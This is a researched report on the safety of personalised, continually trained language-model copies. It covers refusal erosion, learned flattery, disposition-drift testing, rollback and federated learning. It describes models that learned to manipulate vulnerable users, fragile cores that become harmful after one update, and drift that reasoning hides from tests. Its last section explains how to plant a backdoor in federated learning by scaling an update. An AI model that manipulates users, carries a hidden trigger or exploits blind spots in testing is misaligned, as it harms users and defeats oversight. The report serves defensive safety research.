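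They then built fragile language models by a different method, starting from Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model both to behave well with its current weights and to behave badly with the weights it would have after one training step on 32 harmless Alpaca examples. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Test | Original, before update | Original, after | Fragile, before update | Fragile, after |
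|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 97.5% | 97.3% | 95.4% | 8.5% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8% | 58.2% | 54.9% | 6.2% |
| Score for revealing facts it was meant to forget | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The trap also worked with examples other than those 32. Other Alpaca examples gave nearly the same result, and with Dolly the fragile Llama gave safe answers to 22.3% of the harmful requests. But with mathematics problems it gave safe answers to 92.3%, so an update that differs enough from the expected one may not set off the trap. Bakman and colleagues failed to build a working trap when they made the training step ten times smaller.

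The original models barely changed, which is reassuring for anyone personalising an ordinary core. Bakman and colleagues say they have not shown that this fragility arises by itself, but they think milder forms might, such as a model that fails after many harmless updates. Somebody could also publish a fragile core on purpose, and users would have trouble detecting the tampering.

A safety test passed by the original model is therefore little evidence of how a personal copy will behave after it has learned from someone. Testing the copy after an update can show how it behaves now, but can't establish that it will be safe after the next one. Bakman and colleagues recommend also examining the weights, and testing how a model reacts to updates before releasing it.

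### What if the only teacher likes flattery?

The translator's reactions can also teach her copy the wrong things, even if its refusals stay intact. She might approve whenever it tells her that a contract is fine, which could teach it to say so when the contract has problems. As with the excessively polite customers, a personal copy has no other users whose reactions could outweigh hers.

Feedback from other users does not reliably correct a shared model, however. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models by reinforcement learning on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A shared model may therefore learn to behave differently with vulnerable users. A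 vulnerable person's own copy would not even need to learn to identify her, since all its feedback comes from her.

For such a person, the harm can be serious even if it affects no one else. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve people's well-being, argues that rewarding affirmation teaches models to confuse emotional support with endorsement. It describes conversations in which models kept affirming the delusions of frightened or confused users who needed encouragement to check them against reality.

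Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in a Meta study titled *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human judgments on pairs of answers. In all three, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, where hired workers played the part of users, they preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers from different models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries.

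These gaps are small, and agreement is often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found many of the positive gaps in cases where the user's claim was valid. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A personal copy is probably more like Chatbot Arena, because its feedback comes from someone judging answers to her own questions. The preference for agreement was also stronger in conversations where the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, so some people's copies would learn more flattery than an average over thousands of people suggests.

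### Tests of flattery in personalised models

The most direct experiments put personal information in the prompt and don't change the weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages for invented people, each designed to get a model to agree when it shouldn't. They sent these to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person. Putting a matching profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

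The controls suggest that social and personal content caused the increase in inappropriate agreement. Somebody else's profile made little difference, and a long series of science, mathematics and programming questions slightly reduced such agreement. When that series came between the profile and the message, the total increase was only 2.42 points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement, though not in GPT 5.1, so some developers have evidently made progress on the problem.

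*OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with long-term memory, checks whether they flatter users by confirming memories that don't exist, which ordinary chatbots have less occasion to do. If the translator wrote "as I told you, this agency always pays within 30 days", a flattering assistant would agree even if its notes contained no record of this.

Text memory clearly has this problem, but there is less evidence about whether training the weights on one person's approval makes it worse. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with an AI judge instructed to favour values such as supportiveness or social harmony. For comparison, they also trained it with a judge instructed to favour the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.88% with the original values and 36.93% with their opposites. This difference of 2.95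 percentage points had grown from 0.34 at step 10 and 1.66 at step 500.

That effect is small, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had chosen 20 values likely to produce it. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions. But the judge's written criteria for supportiveness came to include validating users' views, even though the instructions never asked for flattery. A company that told a judge to make each copy "supportive" of its owner could make the same mistake.

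None of these experiments trained a copy for months on one real person's reactions. Kongsilp's simulations, in which adapters learned from customers who were grateful despite being badly served, come closer. But they measured task success, which doesn't capture flattery on matters of opinion.

### Keeping safety training during personal training

The simplest defence is to mix refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 500 examples it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%. All three rates were still several times the original model's 5.5%.

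Alssum and colleagues got much better results by treating the loss of safety training as ordinary forgetting. They borrowed several methods from research on continual learning, and the most dependable was Dark Experience Replay. Before the user's data arrives, the provider stores a few hundred safety prompts with the safe model's scores for every possible next token. Training then minimises

error on the user's data + *λ* × (copy's scores − stored scores)²

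where *λ* sets how much the second part counts. The stored scores contain more information than a written refusal does, because they include how likely the safe model thought every alternative was.

Another method, Learning without Forgetting, needs no safety prompts. It keeps the copy's last hidden states close to the original model's while both process the user's data. The table shows the two methods' results when the task was school mathematics. "Poisoned" data contained the stated share of harmful examples. The last column gives refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts after training on the 10% mixture.

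| Training method | Attack success, clean data | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned | Mathematics solved, clean data | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 24.8% | 1.3% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 22.0% | 14.4% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 20.4% | 3.0% |

Both methods lower task scores by a few points. Replay's more noticeable drawback is that the model refuses harmless requests, as a translator of crime novels would soon find. Learning without Forgetting avoids most of these refusals, and it fails badly only when a fifth of the data is harmful, which is unlikely in an ordinary mailbox. It may therefore suit a personal assistant better, even though replay is the stronger defence.

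A third method, penalising changes to the weights that matter most for safety, still left the attack success rate on clean mathematics data at 44.8%.

Someone who trains an adapter at home may have no good safety examples to mix in, which *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes as a common problem. Some researchers therefore try to repair the adapter after training, as *CSULoRA* (2026) does. An earlier repair method, SafeLoRA, compares the core's weights before and after its safety training to find the directions in which that training moved them. It then projects the adapter's changes back where they stray too far from those directions. SafeLoRA needs no data, but in Alssum and colleagues' tests with 10% poisoned data, attacks still succeeded 24.4% of the time after training on mathematics and 72.4% of the time after training on sentiment labelling.

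### Tightening the limit when the data looks risky

Training can also penalise the copy whenever its answers become too different from the core's. A strong penalty preserves safety but prevents the copy from learning much about its user, and a weak one does the reverse. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, adjust the penalty for each batch of data. A separate program estimates how risky the batch is on a scale *s* from 0 to 1. The training then minimises

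(1 − *β*) × error on the user's data + *β* × difference from the core

with *β* = *β*min + (*β*max − *β*min)*s*. Risky batches get a high *β*, so the copy stays close to the core and learns little from them. The estimate comes either from a language model that judges the answers or from a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden states before it writes anything.

Goel and colleagues trained five models, each with three to eight billion weights, for 20 passes over 300 harmful examples. Ordinary training raised the attack success rate to about 97%. With the adjustable penalty, the rate ended between 1.67% and 9.06%. A fixed penalty kept it between 4.33% and 14%, so much of the protection came from having any penalty at all. For one of the Llama models, both penalties resulted in a rate of 6.67%.

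The adjustable penalty worked less well when the training data contained no openly harmful requests. Training on 100 examples that taught the models to see themselves as absolutely obedient raised the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 3.44% to 22.83%, and the penalty reduced it only to 16%.

Personal data is likely to expose the same weakness. The risk estimator would rate the translator's emails as harmless and set a low penalty, but even harmless data can erode refusals. An estimator that checks for harmful requests is also unlikely to flag flattery. A modest penalty on every batch may be better for a personal copy, although the copy would learn her style less well.

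Adapters do make these defences easier to run. Both replay and the penalty compare the model being trained with the original model's scores. A fully retrained copy would need a second, untouched model to produce those scores, but software using an adapter can produce them by switching the adapter off. Goel and colleagues compute the scores once, before training, and store them.

Most of these experiments involve a single round of fine-tuning, whereas a personal copy may go through hundreds. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for learning preferences one after another. It trains hardest on preferences the model hasn't yet mastered and repeats some old examples. It then weakens the parts of each new adapter update that overlap with earlier ones, so that they interfere less with what the model already knows. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that it retains earlier preferences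 better than existing methods do. Such a method could also retain a user's bad habits, so somebody would have to decide which earlier lessons to protect.

### Task datasets are not personal histories

The main objection to applying these findings to the translator is that hardly any of the training data resembled hers. Qi and colleagues used general instructions, Alssum and colleagues used mathematics, code and film reviews, and the experiments on emergent misalignment used deliberately bad code or advice. The work on personal adapters described earlier used real people's histories, but its results cover accuracy and style, not safety.

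Training on a user's real history could be safer. An adapter that only learns to omit exclamation marks may never affect refusals, much as training on sentiment labelling barely affected them. The developers of current models have also had years to respond to the 2023 findings.

But there are also reasons to expect worse. Personal data is scarce, so people train on it many times. Bakman and colleagues cite work in which overfitting a model to as few as ten harmless examples broke its refusals. They also cite studies in which unusual but harmless examples did particular damage, and personal mail may be unusual in similar ways.

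A developer could settle much of this with volunteers. Each would train an adapter on their own mail, and a program on their device would ask the model the same questions with and without the adapter. The questions should include harmful requests, open-ended questions like those used to test for emergent misalignment, and mistaken claims that invite agreement. Some should also resemble the copy's normal work, because *Conditional misalignment* found problems in that setting that the standard questions missed. The program would only have to send back the scores, so nobody else would need to read the mail.

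## How far can copies drift, and can the drift be measured or limited?

A personal copy that trains every night is updated hundreds of times a year, and its owner wants it to change. If the translator's copy stops using exclamation marks, as she wants, that is intended personalisation. If the same training makes it worse at legal vocabulary, it has lost a skill. If it also becomes more likely to agree with her, or to answer requests it used to refuse, its dispositions have changed. One update can cause all three kinds of change, so a tester has to measure how much the copy has changed and identify which kinds of change occurred.

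A copy that never changed would represent its user poorly, because people change too. Kim and Kim divided their users' histories into five periods and found that topics, vocabulary and style differed more between the first and last periods than between random samples of the same person's writing. Some of that shift presumably reflected new subjects rather than new tastes, but an assistant has to follow both.

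### One number for drift

To measure drift, a tester gives the copy and the original core the same fixed set of reference prompts and compares the probabilities they assign to each possible next token. For one prompt, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Schneider and colleagues used to check deletions, is the sum, over all tokens, of

*p*(copy) × log(*p*(copy)/*p*(core))

and the drift is the average of this sum over all the prompts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

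Suppose the core refuses a particular harmful request with a probability of 0.99, and the copy refuses it with a probability of 0.80. If refusing and complying are the only two outcomes, the divergence is

0.80 × log(0.80/0.99) + 0.20 × log(0.20/0.01) ≈ 0.43 nats

This is a serious change, since the copy now complies one time in five instead of one time in a hundred. But if the tester uses 1,000 prompts and the other 999 are unchanged, the average is only about 0.0004 nats. The average would be nearly the same if the probability of refusal fell from 0.99 to 0.987 on each of 1,000 harmful requests, which hardly anyone would notice. The average alone doesn't distinguish these two copies, so it makes sense to report the worst prompts as well.

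The measured drift also depends on the direction of the comparison. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, measures the core relative to the copy instead. In that direction, the same fall in refusals comes to 0.18 nats.

### Forgetting skills

In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) measured drift in three models with about a billion weights each. They trained one rank-8 adapter per model on three tasks in a row, with 500 examples of each: judging whether central-bank statements favoured higher or lower interest rates, answering school science questions, and solving arithmetic problems. After each stage, they tested the model on all three tasks and measured its drift on a separate reference set. A personal copy would probably learn in the same way, with one adapter that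 keeps training, although these tasks are not personal data.

The table shows drift in nats after each stage and average accuracy on the three tasks before and after all the training. The starting accuracies are calculated from the gains the paper reports.

| Model | Drift after bank statements | After science | After arithmetic | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.02 | 3.68 | 8.02 | 40.4% | 32.0% |
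| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.47 | 0.37 | 3.27 | 38.0% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.49 | 0.66 | 3.80 | 42.5% | 48.5% |

Gemma forgot the most, with its accuracy on bank statements falling from 54.7% to 31.0% after the science training. The arithmetic stage moved every model further than the other two stages did, whether it came first or last. In the order shown here, it also made all three models worse at arithmetic. The training answers contained only the final number, so the models may have become less likely to work through a problem before answering.

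Llama drifted 3.80 nats and still ended up more accurate than it began, so a large drift does not have to be harmful. Across both task orders, the correlation between drift and average accuracy was −0.68. It was −0.85 in the original order and −0.29 in the reversed order, and the latter could easily be due to chance. Paula and colleagues call KL divergence a useful signal for monitoring, but they don't think it is ready to be used to trigger automatic intervention.

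Researchers disagree about how closely drift tracks forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that a model's divergence from the core on the new task predicts how much it forgets of the old ones. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives an R² of 0.96 for that relationship, which means that drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its own models and datasets, or about 27% of the variation, and notes that the evidence for the closer relationship came mostly from synthetic tasks.

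The choice of prompts may explain part of the disagreement. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves an upper limit on a model's loss on an old task, which depends on the model's divergence on prompts from that task. Staying close to the core on new data protects old skills only if the new data resemble the old. The translator's copy could therefore stay close to the core on her emails and still get worse at tax questions, and a reference set of emails would not show the decline.

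How a copy learns also affects how far it drifts. *RL's Razor* found that training on the model's own outputs reached the same performance as fine-tuning on fixed text from elsewhere, with much less drift. An assistant that learns from its owner's reactions to its drafts would probably drift less than one trained on the fixed text of her sent mail, although her reactions can teach it to flatter her.

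### Detecting a change of disposition

A copy can keep its skills while gradually losing its safety training. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) calls this alignment erosion and warns that a central server may be unable to measure it in each user's copy. Even with full access to a copy, a tester has to distinguish real change from random variation between runs.

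The test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) has 30 questions on self-interest, which ask whether the model would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. Another 30 ask whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. The test also includes 35 harmful requests, and a second model classifies the answers.

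To measure the test's noise, Kaplan asked each model every question twice. The true difference between the two rounds is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 versions of his models, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest. He then calculated the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time. On self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, and between 6.5 and 11 points for the same model without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. On harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from the tested models' own randomness, so adding questions helps more than using a better judge. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

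Kaplan created drift of known strength by training adapters on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers. As in the insecure-code experiments, he compared each result with a matched control, here an adapter trained on correct answers to the same questions. The table shows the change in Qwen's rate of acceptable answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
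|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

This change would not have shown up in a single overall score. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, Kaplan tested seven dispositions, and the model trained entirely on harmful advice scored only 2.6 points lower overall, well within the noise, even though its score on self-interest fell by about 18 points. A disposition chosen because it fell the most will often look worse than it is, so he wrote new questions and measured again, which gave the 12 points in the table.

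Most of the change did not show when the model reasoned before answering. At 75% harmful answers, a model that was 30 points worse with reasoning off would have passed a test with reasoning on. Just 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, was enough to mask about four fifths of the drift. Kaplan found little sign that the model was concealing bad intentions, since its reasoning was about as acceptable as its answers. One explanation he offers is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed the model's direct answers.

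On a phone that generates 52 tokens a second, 256 tokens of reasoning delay every answer by about five seconds and use up battery, so owners and vendors have good reason to switch the reasoning off. If the developer tested the model with reasoning on, the results won't apply to copies running without it.

Anyone with the weights can also inspect the model's hidden states. Kaplan used published software to measure how far these had moved in directions associated with particular traits. At 75% harmful answers, the power-seeking reading had reached 71% of its eventual shift, the same proportion as the model's behaviour without reasoning. However, training on correct advice alone moved this reading about twice as far as the harmful content then moved it, without making the model's behaviour more self-interested. A high reading shows that the model has changed, as a personal copy is expected to,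 but does not necessarily mean that it has become more self-interested.

Putting 100 harmful medical exchanges in Qwen's prompt, without any training, shifted its answers on self-interest by at most one point. This is mildly encouraging for assistants that store what they learn as text. But 100 examples are far fewer than 6,000, and Kaplan ran this test only with reasoning on. The model sometimes reasoned until it ran out of tokens, and it left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered.

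Kaplan advises organisations to fine-tune twice, once with the questionable part of their data and once without it. This is harder to do with a real mailbox than with medical advice, because nobody knows in advance which of the translator's emails are questionable. Rare failures are also hard to measure. Kaplan calculates that telling a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and the translator is unlikely to write that many emails in a year.

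### Does drift build up?

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) propose the Alignment Drift Hypothesis in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* The hypothesis is that a well-behaved AI system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications if the tests its developers use to keep selecting for good behaviour are fixed and unreliable. Each round removes the faults the tests can find, while the others accumulate. Clymer and colleagues did only limited testing of the hypothesis and don't believe it always holds.

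*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) gives a simple model of how small errors can add up in an assistant's stored beliefs about its user, rather than in its weights. If misleading evidence appears with probability *ρ* at each step and lowers the log-odds of a true belief by *γ* on average, the log-odds fall by about *ργT* after *T* steps. Suppose the translator's assistant is 99% sure that she wants realistic deadlines (log-odds of 4.6). If one conversation in ten lowers the log-odds by 0.5 and the rest contain no evidence about deadlines, its confidence will fall to 50% after about 92 conversations, even though her preference hasn't changed.

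Drift will correct itself, by the same calculation, if the other conversations regularly confirm the true belief and so cancel the errors. The paper's remedy is to let the assistant revise a stored belief only when the evidence is good enough, because refusing all revisions would fail as soon as she really changed her mind.

Some experiments support the milder view. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tracked several measures of alignment during training. With ordinary fine-tuning, the worst-affected measures generally moved away from the original model, but some, including sycophancy, worsened early and then partly recovered. With reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, most measures stayed close to the original throughout. In Paula and colleagues' study, Qwen's drift fell slightly after the second task. Kaplan found that correct medical advice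 did not make either model more self-interested. A freelance translator's email is surely more like that correct advice than like a dataset in which a quarter of the answers are harmful.

Training on the same correct advice did weaken refusals, though. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and treats them as exploratory, but they agree with the earlier findings on harmless data.

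A shared model can also change over time. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Mild drift seems the more likely outcome for most users. But none of these experiments followed a copy through hundreds of updates, and Paula and colleagues' sequence had only three. A provider with a million users also needs to know about the few copies that behave very differently from the average.

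### Testing the path as well as the starting point

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, like Chan, consider it impractical to test every copy after every update. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, they instead propose studying the paths that copies tend to follow.

Before release, evaluators would let many copies learn in a sandbox, a controlled environment with simulated users. Some of these users would behave normally, some would try to corrupt the copy, and some would adjust to its behaviour. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause the learning and test each copy's abilities and dispositions. The results would show which kinds of behaviour a copy can develop and how often ordinary use produces them. The evaluators would also use the results to train a monitor, a program that forecasts how a copy will behave after learning from new material, based on that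 material and the copy's present state.

Pacchiardi and colleagues give no costs, but Kaplan's test allows a rough estimate of how many replies the testing would need. Kaplan gives a model each of 395 prompts twice, which produces 790 replies. Testing a million copies after every nightly update would take 790 million replies a night, or about 288 billion a year. A sandbox with 1,000 simulated users, where each user's copy is tested once a week for a simulated year, would need about 41 million replies, however many real customers there are. The evaluators would also have to run the simulated conversations and 365,000 nightly updates, but a large company could do this.

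The monitor is harder to scale because it has to run for each copy. It needs that copy's state and the user's new data, such as her mail, so it must either run on her device or send that data to someone else.

The forecasts may also fail, for two reasons that Pacchiardi and colleagues take from the mathematics of changing systems. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences at the start grow until prediction becomes impossible, so two copies with almost identical histories might end up behaving quite differently. A system may also have several attractors, states that it settles into from different starting points. All 1,000 simulated users could lead their copies to harmless behaviour while an unusual real user leads hers to behaviour nobody has tested. Testing can prove that such a danger exists by finding one bad path, but it cannot rule the danger out, however many good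 paths it finds. It is unknown whether personal copies behave like this, and Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to start finding out with the learning systems already in use.

Random checks on real copies would help to fill this gap. If one copy in 1,000 is unsafe, a provider needs about 3,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe copy, because the chance that *n* checks find none is 0.999 to the power *n*. If the test recognises only half of the unsafe copies it examines, the provider needs about 6,000 checks.

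The number of checks needed barely depends on how many copies exist, so checking a sample takes much less work than testing every copy. At 790 replies per check, 3,000 checks take about 2.4 million replies. But even if all 3,000 came back clean, nearly 1,000 copies in a million could still be unsafe, and the results would be out of date after the next update.

### Regions where every update is safe

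Another approach limits the updates themselves, so that fewer copies need testing. In *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues calculate a region around a model's current weights in which every setting meets a chosen standard, such as at least 90% accuracy on an earlier task. After an update, their method moves any weight outside the region back to the nearest permitted value. The guarantee then holds whatever the new training data contained, even if someone tampered with it.

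In the simplest version, each weight gets a lower and an upper limit, and the program works out the lowest and highest output these limits allow. If a weight may lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and the input is 2, the result lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The calculation for the next layer must cover that whole range as well as the range of the layer's own weights, so the estimate becomes more cautious with each layer. In a deep network, the permitted range for the early layers' weights can shrink until those layers are practically frozen. In their tests with language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore kept the model fixed and certified only a single layer on top, which classified hate speech or the sentiment of short texts. Nobody has yet shown that the method gives useful guarantees for an adapter that writes emails.

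The guarantee can also severely limit learning. In one experiment, a small network that had learned to recognise two handwritten digits had to learn two more without leaving its guaranteed region. It reached only 20% accuracy on the new pair, but 73% when the researchers used a few examples of the future task to choose which weights could move further. A provider could do something similar with typical emails, but it can't know what a particular user will want next year.

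The standard is again an average, and the provider can estimate it only from a limited number of test examples. For an accuracy measured on *N* examples, the safety margin at 95% confidence is √(log 20/(2*N*)). That is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million examples. Such a certificate could guarantee that a copy still refuses most harmful requests, but it would not rule out a copy whose refusals failed on one prompt in 1,000.

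### Caps on distance

A simpler limit is a cap on the KL divergence from the core, or a penalty like the one Goel and colleagues adjusted for each batch. Either involves the same trade-off between safety and learning. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) argues that once training has reached such a limit, what matters is the direction of the update, so a well-designed program would use the permitted distance for changes the user will notice.

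A cap on average drift still allows large changes on a few prompts, as described earlier. If the limit is an average of 0.01 nats over 1,000 prompts, the total can reach 10 nats. Going from refusing a request 99% of the time to never refusing it adds 4.6 nats, so the copy could completely stop refusing two such requests and stay within the limit.

The provider could instead cap each prompt separately. A limit of 0.05 nats would keep a 99% refusal rate from falling below about 94%. But it would also prevent intended changes. If the core ends a greeting with an exclamation mark 30% of the time, a copy that never does so has moved by 0.36 nats on that prompt. A sensible provider would therefore set a strict limit on prompts that test safety and a loose one on prompts such as requests to draft emails. The strict limit would protect only against dangers that the safety prompts cover.

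### Going back to an earlier version

Software can also undo drift. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest circuit-breakers that pause learning or restore an earlier version when a monitor can no longer predict where a copy is heading. They also suggest gated adaptation, which limits a copy's accumulated experience to the span over which the monitor can make reliable predictions.

Paula and colleagues plan to test automatic rollback at a KL threshold, and their existing results show why the threshold is hard to set. A limit of 3 nats would have correctly undone the arithmetic training for all three models, whose average accuracy had fallen. But it would also have undone Gemma's first training stage, which had raised its average accuracy from 40.4% to 52.2%.

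A periodic reset needs no threshold. The assistant discards its adapter every month, say, and starts again from the tested core. If the translator sends ten emails a day and the copy needs close to 100 to imitate her, it won't write like her for about ten days after each reset. She can avoid this by keeping her old mail and retraining the copy on it immediately. This removes errors that built up through repeated updating, but not habits the copy learns from the mail itself, such as promising next-day delivery.

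## What happens when separate copies exchange what they have learned?

The limits and resets described so far assume that each copy learns alone, which wastes effort. If the translator's copy takes a month to learn how French publishers like to hear about a price increase, each of her colleagues' copies needs a month to learn it too. Designers therefore let copies exchange what they have learned, while the mail they learned it from stays on each user's computer. The exchange also lets other people's data influence her model again.

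### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), a team at Google, introduced the standard method, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A server holds the shared model, and training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the server picks a random fraction of the devices and sends them the current weights. Each device trains the model on its own data, usually for several passes, and sends back the change it made, Δₖ. The server then calculates

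new weights = old weights + Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × Δₖ

where *n*ₖ is the number of training examples on device *k*, and *n* is the total for all the devices in that round.

Suppose three members of the translator's cooperative take part, with 100, 300 and 600 emails. The first member's computer raises a certain weight by 0.10, the second leaves it unchanged, and the third lowers it by 0.05. The shared weight changes by 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.6 × 0.05 = −0.02. The server does the same for every other weight and starts the next round.

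Devices make several training passes before each upload because sending data takes longer than computing. McMahan and colleagues assumed that a phone could upload at most about 1 MB per second and would take part only while charging on free wi-fi. More training between rounds cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. At 1 MB per second, the 8.4 MB adapter from the earlier example takes about eight seconds to upload, while the full weights of a 14 GB model take nearly four hours.

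Averaging works only if the copies have a common starting point. Two networks can do the same job with their internal parts in a different order, and their average is then useless. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 images. The average of a pair was much worse than either network when the two had started from different random weights, but better than both when they had started from the same weights. Personal copies of one core share a starting point, but a member who has switched to a different core can't take part in the averaging.

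Adapters complicate averaging because the update to each matrix is a product, *BA*. If one member has *B* = 1 and *A* = 1, and another has *B* = −1 and *A* = −1, both adapters make the same change, since both products equal 1. But the two *B*s average to zero, as do the two *A*s, so a server that averages them separately erases the change both members learned. The server could average the products instead, but the average of 100 rank-8 updates can have a rank as high as 800, which is too high for a small adapter.

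### A shared core again

Federated averaging produces a shared model that learns from all its users and has most of the drawbacks described earlier. In the example, the member with the most mail determined which way the weight moved, and could pass on a bad habit just as easily.

Removing one member's contribution is no easier than before. McMahan and colleagues consider it a privacy advantage that the server has no reason to keep an update after applying it. But if the server has deleted the updates, nobody can work out what that member contributed. To remove the contribution, the coordinator would have to go back to a version from before that member joined and repeat the training with everyone else, whose computers may no longer hold the same mail.

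Personalised federated learning avoids some of this by averaging only part of each model. *Learning Evolving Preferences* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to programs that recommend products or music. One part of the model turns the items a person has viewed into lists of numbers that describe them, and another uses those lists to predict what the person will want next. The server averages the first part across all users, on the grounds that people understand items in similar ways, while the second part stays on each user's device. To prevent forgetting without storing old data, each device also penalises the shared part for describing new items very differently from how its previous version described them.

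For the translator, this might mean a shared adapter for legal vocabulary and a private one for tone. In Zhang, Xue and colleagues' system, though, a personal habit can still end up in the shared part, because each device trains both parts together to reduce the same error and nothing forces the habit into the private part. Each device also uploads a summary of its user's recent behaviour, which the server uses to find similar users and send back a blend of their summaries. The server keeps the uploaded summaries in a growing store, which gives up part of the advantage McMahan and colleagues saw in updates that nobody needs to keep.

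In an older design, users instead help the server build a different model for each of them. *Unsupervised Model Personalization while Preserving Privacy and Scalability*, by De Lange, Leonardis and colleagues, describes a server with several expert models, each trained on a different task. A user's device measures how much small changes to each weight affect each expert's output on the user's pictures, and sends the server only these "importance" values. The server then merges the experts into one model for that user by averaging each weight across the experts, counting an expert more heavily where the weight is more important. If a weight is 0.2 in one expert and 0.8 in another, with importances of 3 and 1, the merged weight is (3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8)/4 = 0.35.

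This takes little computation because the server never trains anything for an individual user, and one user's data doesn't affect another's model. But De Lange and colleagues found that the importance values depended much more on the model than on the user's data, so the merged models were probably much less personal than intended.

### One client among a hundred

A coordinator that averages changes from devices it doesn't control has to expect some of those changes to be malicious. An attacker might try to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that affects the model only in certain situations. For example, a backdoor could make every member's assistant recommend a particular agency whenever a client asks for one.

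*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes how an attacker can put a backdoor into a shared model by training a copy that contains it and multiplying the resulting change before submitting it. Without the multiplication, averaging cancels most of the change, and further training soon removes the rest. Suppose there are 100 clients with equal amounts of data, and 99 honest ones raise a weight by 0.01. An attacker who wants to lower it by 1 reports a change of −100. The average is (99 × 0.01 − 100)/100 ≈ −0.99, so the weight falls by almost the full amount the attacker wanted in one round. The attack works best late in training, when the honest changes have become small.

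The usual defence is to clip each update. The server treats the update as one long list of numbers and calculates its length, ‖Δ‖, the square root of the sum of their squares. It then replaces Δ with

Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/*S*)

which leaves short updates alone and shrinks longer ones to length *S*. With 100 equal clients, one client can now move the average by at most *S*/100, however large a change it reports. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) assumes that the attacker knows the limit and always stays within it. The paper therefore also considers adding a little random noise, enough to disturb a backdoor.

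The limit applies to each client in each round. Ten accomplices can move the average by *S*/10, and a single attacker who takes part in 500 rounds can move it by up to 5*S* in total if the honest clients' updates don't counteract the change. *MPAF* (2022) reports that an attacker who added fake clients reduced the shared model's accuracy even when the server both clipped updates and used a trimmed mean, which ignores the highest and lowest values for each weight. A cooperative of translators who know each other can keep fake members out more easily than an app that anyone can install.

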